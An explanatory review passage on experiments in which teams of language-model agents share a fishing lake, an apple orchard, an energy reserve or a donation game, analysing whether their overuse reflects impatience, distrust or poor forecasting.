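An agent can gain from a small excess, however. Suppose one agent takes 11 tons. The lake starts the next month with 98, and the group can restore it if each agent catches 9.6 tons that month. The agent that cheated gains 1 ton in the first month and loses 0.4 in the second. But if all five take 10 tons every month from then on, the shortfall doubles each month and the lake is empty in the seventh. A group therefore needs to notice and correct a small overshoot early.

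Most of the models did much worse than that. For eight of the thirteen models in the main results, no group lasted the year. Several took all 100 tons in the first month, which left each agent with an average of 20 tons instead of 120. GPT-4o did best, lasting the year in 8 of 15 runs, followed by Claude 3 Opus with 7 and GPT-4-turbo with 6. These models are long out of date, so their failure rates now matter less than the effects of changing the game.

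In one test, the researchers added a sentence to each agent's memory that gave the sustainable limit and warned that the stock would shrink if everyone took more. Groups then survived about four months longer on average, and each agent's total catch rose by 29 tons. In a separate test, the researchers asked models to choose a catch on their own, without a group discussion. The models chose a sustainable amount at most 30 per cent of the time. Differences in this score accounted for 92 per cent of the variation between models in how long their groups survived.

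Piatti and colleagues conclude that most models failed because they could not work out the long-term effects of their choices on the group. This is plausible for models that emptied the lake in a month, but the added sentence told all five agents the same limit, which gave them a common target as well as a forecast. Showing the sentence to only one agent would separate the two effects. The correlation is also weaker evidence than it looks, since a model that is good at arithmetic is often good at negotiating too.

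When the researchers stopped the four best models from talking, overuse rose by about a fifth. In most conversations, the agents had agreed on limits at or below the sustainable one. Talking may have helped by spreading a correct calculation or by reassuring each agent about the others, but the experiment does not show which. Trust did matter in some way. When a newcomer told to care only about its own profit joined four GPT-4o agents after three months, the share of runs that lasted the year fell from 53 to 33 per cent.

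### An orchard with the rule written down

*OpenSocialJax* (Guo, Fang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight much newer models in OpenHarvest, an extension of Commons Harvest. Five agents share an orchard of six patches. The prompt states the usual regrowth rule, including that a bare patch produces nothing for the rest of the trial.

Other rules are hidden from the agents. Apples come in up to five colours and turn from unripe to ripe to over-ripe. Each colour gives the highest reward at one of these stages, and agents learn which one by eating the apples. The stage at which an agent eats an apple also affects how fast that tree regrows. If nobody eats an apple, it eventually rots, and its tree then produces a new one regardless of what is around it.

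The agents cannot send messages and are told in the prompt that only their own points count. They can fire a beam that sends a rival back to a starting point and freezes it for 12 steps. A trial lasts at most 400 steps, after which the orchard resets with the same layout and rules. Each agent carries into the next trial a record of the payoffs it has discovered and a short list of lessons it writes for itself. An episode consists of five trials. Each model played three episodes as a team of five copies, with a different orchard in each episode.

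No team kept its orchard alive to the end of a trial. Seven of the models stripped the orchard early every time and did not make it last longer as they gained experience. Claude Opus 5.5 kept the orchard productive for much longer and earned the most.

| Model | Payoffs known by the last trial | Apples eaten at best-paying stage | Points per apple | Return per agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 76% | 72% | 0.84 | 13.5 |
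| GPT-6-Sol | 78% | 52% | 0.73 | 10.2 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 72% | 46% | 0.69 | 9.3 |
| GPT-6-Luna | 63% | 42% | 0.66 | 8.9 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 76% | 37% | 0.62 | 8.9 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 73% | 37% | 0.63 | 8.6 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 69% | 37% | 0.61 | 8.4 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 71% | 35% | 0.61 | 8.3 |

Dividing the returns by the points per apple suggests that each Claude agent ate about 16 apples per trial and each of the others about 14. Leaving apples so that more could grow therefore accounts for the smaller part of Claude's lead. The larger part came from eating apples when they were worth most, which also takes patience and works only if no rival eats them first.

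### How Claude's restraint faded

After the first trial, one Claude agent noted that a patch had not regrown once it and another agent had eaten all its apples. It resolved never to take the last three apples of a patch. Claude's orchards lasted longest in the second trial. From the third trial on, almost all its agents concluded that holding back gained them nothing because the others stripped the patches anyway, and the orchards then ran out sooner. The prompt did not mention that the other agents were copies of the same model.

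Each agent's record of how the others behaved changed between the second trial and the fifth, while the regrowth rule and the value of later apples stayed the same. This points to distrust more than to impatience or poor forecasting. The distrust was probably partly self-fulfilling, since each agent that stopped sparing apples gave the other four more reason to stop.

Guo and colleagues also formed mixed teams with one agent from each of five models. Claude's return fell to the level of the other models, and the orchard ran out as fast as it did in teams without Claude. One Claude agent wrote that rivals stripped every patch by about step 50 to 65, and that apples it held back "mostly go to others". Claude still ate apples at their best stage but no longer left any to regrow. The model could still plan ahead, since it had left apples to regrow when it played with its own copies.

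Another Claude agent fired at the neighbour most responsible for stripping the resource, and noted that one or two hits had not stopped it. In the commons game, reinforcement learners revived the resource by keeping rivals out of play almost continuously. A hit in that game removed a player for 25 steps, compared with 12 in the Claude agents' game.

But distrust may be only part of the explanation. To check that OpenHarvest is a social dilemma, the researchers instructed some copies of GPT-6-Luna to care about the whole group and others to care only about their own score. The selfish copies earned more no matter how many of the other four agents cooperated. An agent following an instruction to maximise its own points may therefore over-pick even when it expects its neighbours to cooperate.

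To test why a Claude agent gave up restraint, researchers could place it among four scripted agents that always spare the last apples in a patch. The Claude agent should become restrained again if it had only distrusted the others, but should learn to exploit them if it was pursuing its own score.

The other seven models' behavior is harder to explain. Ignorance of the payoffs was not their main problem, since GPT-6-Sol and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash knew as many payoffs as Claude did. The seven often ate apples before the stage with the highest payoff, which looks like impatience but is also sensible if a rival is about to take the apple.

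In a sample from one GPT-6-Sol game, the agent had another motive for eating apples, which was to learn their rewards. At step 25 of the first trial, it wrote a note to avoid clearing a patch, because hanging apples support regrowth. At steps 34 and 35 it ate two more apples there, partly to find out the reward for over-ripe ones, leaving a single apple in the patch. It had understood the regrowth rule, but to learn the rewards it had to eat apples that it needed to leave for regrowth. Such exploration cannot explain why the orchards also ran out early in the fifth trial, when agents already knew most of the rewards.

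### Why one agent could sustain Cleanup

The same models played a version of Cleanup in which the agents had to discover which combinations of tools remove the waste. In most teams, fewer agents cleaned as the trials went on. Some agents wrote in their notes that they could rely on the others to clean while they harvested.

In the mixed team, however, Claude kept cleaning even after it noticed that one teammate never did. The team collected more apples than any single-model team except the all-Claude team. Claude earned far less than it did in the all-Claude team, while the models that cleaned least gained the most.

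This difference between the games follows from how cooperation works in each. In Cleanup, when one agent removes waste, apples grow for everyone, so a single cooperator can keep the game going. In OpenHarvest, an apple that one agent spares produces new ones only if every neighbour spares it too, so a single cooperator mostly leaves apples for its rivals to eat.

An agent that cares only about its own score may do best to clean the river itself if the others refuse, so Claude's cleaning is not necessarily a sign of generosity. When GPT-6-Luna played the two roles in this game, a lone cooperator among selfish agents earned more than a selfish agent did when nobody cooperated, because apples grow only if someone cleans.

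OpenHarvest ran only three orchards per model, so the small differences between the weaker models are weak evidence that any of them is better than another. Claude's lead is larger, and its agents' notes fit what they did. But the agents could not talk to each other. After the first trial, one Claude agent already had a usable rule about the last three apples, but it could not share the rule with the other four or get them to agree to it. GovSim's results suggest that communication helps, so OpenHarvest may understate how well current models could manage an orchard if they could talk.

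### Four agents and one energy reserve

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues had four copies of GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini-3.1-flash-lite or Grok-4.3 share an energy reserve. Each agent manages an electricity user that has 7.25 kilowatt-hours (kWh) to spare by day and needs 10 kWh at night. If it stores the surplus in its own battery, it is still 2.75 kWh short. It can cover the gap by drawing on the reserve, buying expensive grid energy, or switching off up to 3 kWh of flexible demand.

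The four agents together need 11 kWh a round from the reserve. It holds up to 60 kWh and starts half full, the level at which it refills fastest. Heavy use gradually reduces its capacity, and the prompt includes a warning that this will affect everyone. Each agent is instructed to keep its own supply going for as long as the run lasts, but is not asked to protect the reserve. The agents cannot communicate, and they do not know that the run lasts 24 rounds.

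The researchers varied how fast the reserve refills. When it could regain at least 11 kWh a round, all three models kept it at or very close to its most productive level. When it could regain at most 10 or 9.17 kWh, they overdrew it. The table gives the reserve gap, the average shortfall below the most productive level. A gap of 0 means the reserve never fell below that level, and 1 means it was empty throughout. The last three rows show the researchers' calculations for self-interested optimisers with different discount factors.

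| Users of the reserve | Gap with peak refill of 10 kWh | Gap with peak refill of 9.17 kWh |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.132 | 0.394 |
| Gemini-3.1-flash-lite | 0.241 | 0.455 |
| Grok-4.3 | 0.355 | 0.576 |
| Optimisers, γ = 0.90 | 0.356 | 0.582 |
| Optimisers, γ = 0.92 | 0.042 | 0.326 |
| Optimisers, γ = 0.95 | 0 | 0 |

Even at the slowest regrowth rate, the agents could have preserved the reserve with a small sacrifice. The group needed 11 kWh a night and the reserve could supply 9.17, a shortfall of 1.83. Leaving wear aside, the agents could have closed the gap by each switching off about 0.46 kWh a night. Instead, they nearly emptied the reserve in 29 of the 30 runs. The groups bought more than 93 per cent of their grid energy in the second half of the run, so the same agents that had overused the reserve early had to pay for grid energy later.

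Each optimiser in the table minimises only its own discounted losses, counting a kWh from the grid as twice as bad as a kWh of demand switched off. The optimisers sustain the reserve at γ = 0.95, so self-interest does not make depletion inevitable here. At γ = 0.90, their overuse almost exactly matches Grok's.

### Why the match does not prove impatience

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues say the models behave like impatient optimisers, but do not conclude that the models discount the future internally. They note that limited planning, an incomplete understanding of how the reserve refills, or a failure to coordinate could produce the same behaviour.

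Such a match can arise even from a program with no discount factor. At the slowest refill rate, Grok's four agents together requested about 10.2 kWh a round over the first twelve rounds. A program that requested that amount every round, regardless of the reserve's level or the future, would empty the reserve in round 14 if wear and contributions are left out. Grok's groups emptied it in round 14.3 on average.

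Distrust can also look like impatience. As with the patch of apples, if a perfectly patient agent believes there is a 10 per cent chance each round that the others will drain the reserve or that the run will end, it should act as if its discount factor were 0.90. The prompt did not say how long the run would last, so an agent could reasonably have held such a belief.

Another condition in the same study counts against a fixed discount factor. The reserve refilled faster, but demand was also higher, at 16.2 kWh, so it exceeded the peak refill by the same proportion as before. Optimisers with γ = 0.90 have a gap of 0.193 in this condition, while the models had gaps of 0.630 to 0.717. If Grok had behaved as it did in the main experiment because it discounted at about 0.90, it should have overdrawn the reserve much less here.

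The benchmark calculation covers only users who always contribute, request and switch off the same fractions, and it finds one approximate equilibrium. Patient users may also have a second equilibrium, in which everyone drains the reserve because they expect everyone else to. The result at γ = 0.95 shows that self-interested users could sustain the reserve, but a group that depletes it is not necessarily impatient or irrational.

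Poor forecasting may not be the most likely cause, even though these agents had less information than those in OpenHarvest. Each saw the current level of the reserve and the expected refill but no history, so it could not see that the level had been falling for several rounds. It could still have divided the refill by four and compared the result with its own request.

The researchers also let the models reason more before each choice at the slowest refill rate. Gemini's gap fell from 0.455 to 0.102, which suggests it had not been thinking the problem through. GPT's and Grok's gaps barely changed. Either they still did not make the right calculation, or they made it and expected the others to overdraw anyway.

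### Stating the discount factor

Researchers can test the effect of patience more directly by telling the agents how much to value the future. *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* does this in a donation game and, as noted earlier, finds that most models cooperate more when the stated discount factor, γ, is higher. In each round, one agent can give up 1 unit so that another gains 5. The two never meet again, but the recipient can post a message about the donor for all nine agents to read. An agent that gives now can expect a gift next round if its reputation stays good. That gift is worth 5γ now, compared with the 1 unit given up, so giving can be worthwhile if γ is at least 0.2.

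*Talk, Judge, Cooperate* reports the following rates of giving when the agents believed that the game would continue indefinitely.

| Model | γ = 0.1, with gossip | γ = 0.99, with gossip | γ = 0.99, no gossip |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 Reasoner | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| o4-mini | 1% | 98% | 0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 4% | 69% | 0% |
| Kimi-K2 | 52% | 73% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 Chat | 27% | 94% | 0% |
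| LLaMA 4 Maverick | 24% | 94% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 50% | 60% | 8% |
| GPT-4o Mini | 100% | 99% | 36% |

DeepSeek's reasoning model always gave when it was patient and others would hear about its choice, and never gave when either condition was missing. In its written explanations, the unit saved now outweighed the likely damage to its reputation at γ = 0.1, but the damage outweighed the saving at γ = 0.99. GPT-4o Mini gave just as readily at γ = 0.1, where giving was a losing choice, so its generosity is little evidence of foresight.

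These results show that some models can apply a discount factor when the prompt gives it, but they do not show what discount factor, if any, a model would use if the prompt left it out. The donation game is also not a commons. It has no stock to run down, so it does not test whether a model can forecast the growth of an orchard.

In the column without gossip, the reasoning models kept their money because they saw no way for a gift to come back to them. A researcher who saw only those results might wrongly conclude that the models were short-sighted, although their instructions were to weigh the future almost fully. Studies of shared resources could lead to the same mistake, since Claude's agents reasoned much the same way when they stopped sparing apples.

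The reasoning models also stopped giving almost entirely when they knew the game would last exactly 36 rounds, even with gossip. A known end undermines cooperation through the backward reasoning described earlier for the patch. OpenHarvest's prompt also states when each trial will end, so a model could strip the orchard early for that reason. Claude's notes give its rivals' behavior as the reason instead, but a version with random endings would test whether the fixed length contributes.

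### Separating preferences from mistakes

Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026), in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, try to infer the causes of models' choices from the choices themselves. They had Gemma 4 31B, Muse Glimmer 30B and Qwen 3.8 27B play three kinds of dilemma, including a commons in which two players draw on a stock that collapses if they leave too little. The partner is a simple program, and the prompt states its rule, so the model doesn't have to guess what its partner will do, which leaves little room for distrust.

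The researchers then fit a statistical model with two parts. The first describes what an agent values, including its own earnings, its partner's earnings, equality, and the state of the environment. The second describes how the agent's choices depart from the best way to pursue those values. This second part includes a discount factor, the chance that the agent looks only one step ahead, a tendency to repeat its last action, and random lapses.

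Discounting and short-sighted planning can lead to the same choice, but the size of the later loss affects them differently. Suppose taking more now brings 4 extra points but loses 3 in each of the next two rounds. An agent with a discount factor of γ = 0.5 values the loss at 2.25 and takes more. If the later loss rises to 6 a round, the same agent values it at 4.5 and holds back. An agent that considers only the current round on half its turns, and otherwise plans fully, takes more about half the time in both cases. Researchers can start to tell these agents apart by observing their choices across many combinations of stakes.

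Abels and colleagues used 500 scenarios for each game and repeated 100 of them ten times, which helps distinguish a steady preference from random error. Their full model predicted choices in new scenarios better than versions that assumed perfect planning. A model fitted to one dilemma also helped predict choices in the others. Preferences measured with standard tests, such as dividing money between oneself and someone else, did not consistently predict the language models' choices in the dilemmas. A language model that divides money fairly may therefore still overuse a shared stock.

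The method has weaknesses for the present question. The games last at most five rounds, while the damage in an orchard can take a hundred steps to appear. If a model misreads the partner's rule, the mistake may look like impatience or selfishness in the fit. The fitted discount factor summarizes a model's choices, which can match it well even if the model never calculates discounted rewards.

Versions of Gemma 4 31B and Qwen 3.8 27B also stripped the orchard early in OpenHarvest. Researchers could give them the same orchard with scripted neighbours, disclose the neighbours' rules, and vary the stated discount factor and the length of the trial. If a model then left apples unpicked among restrained neighbours but not among greedy ones, distrust would be the more likely explanation for its overuse. If it stripped the orchard in both cases, researchers could state in the prompt how many apples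 it would later lose through each choice. This would help show whether it had failed to foresee the loss or had judged that the loss would fall mostly on others.
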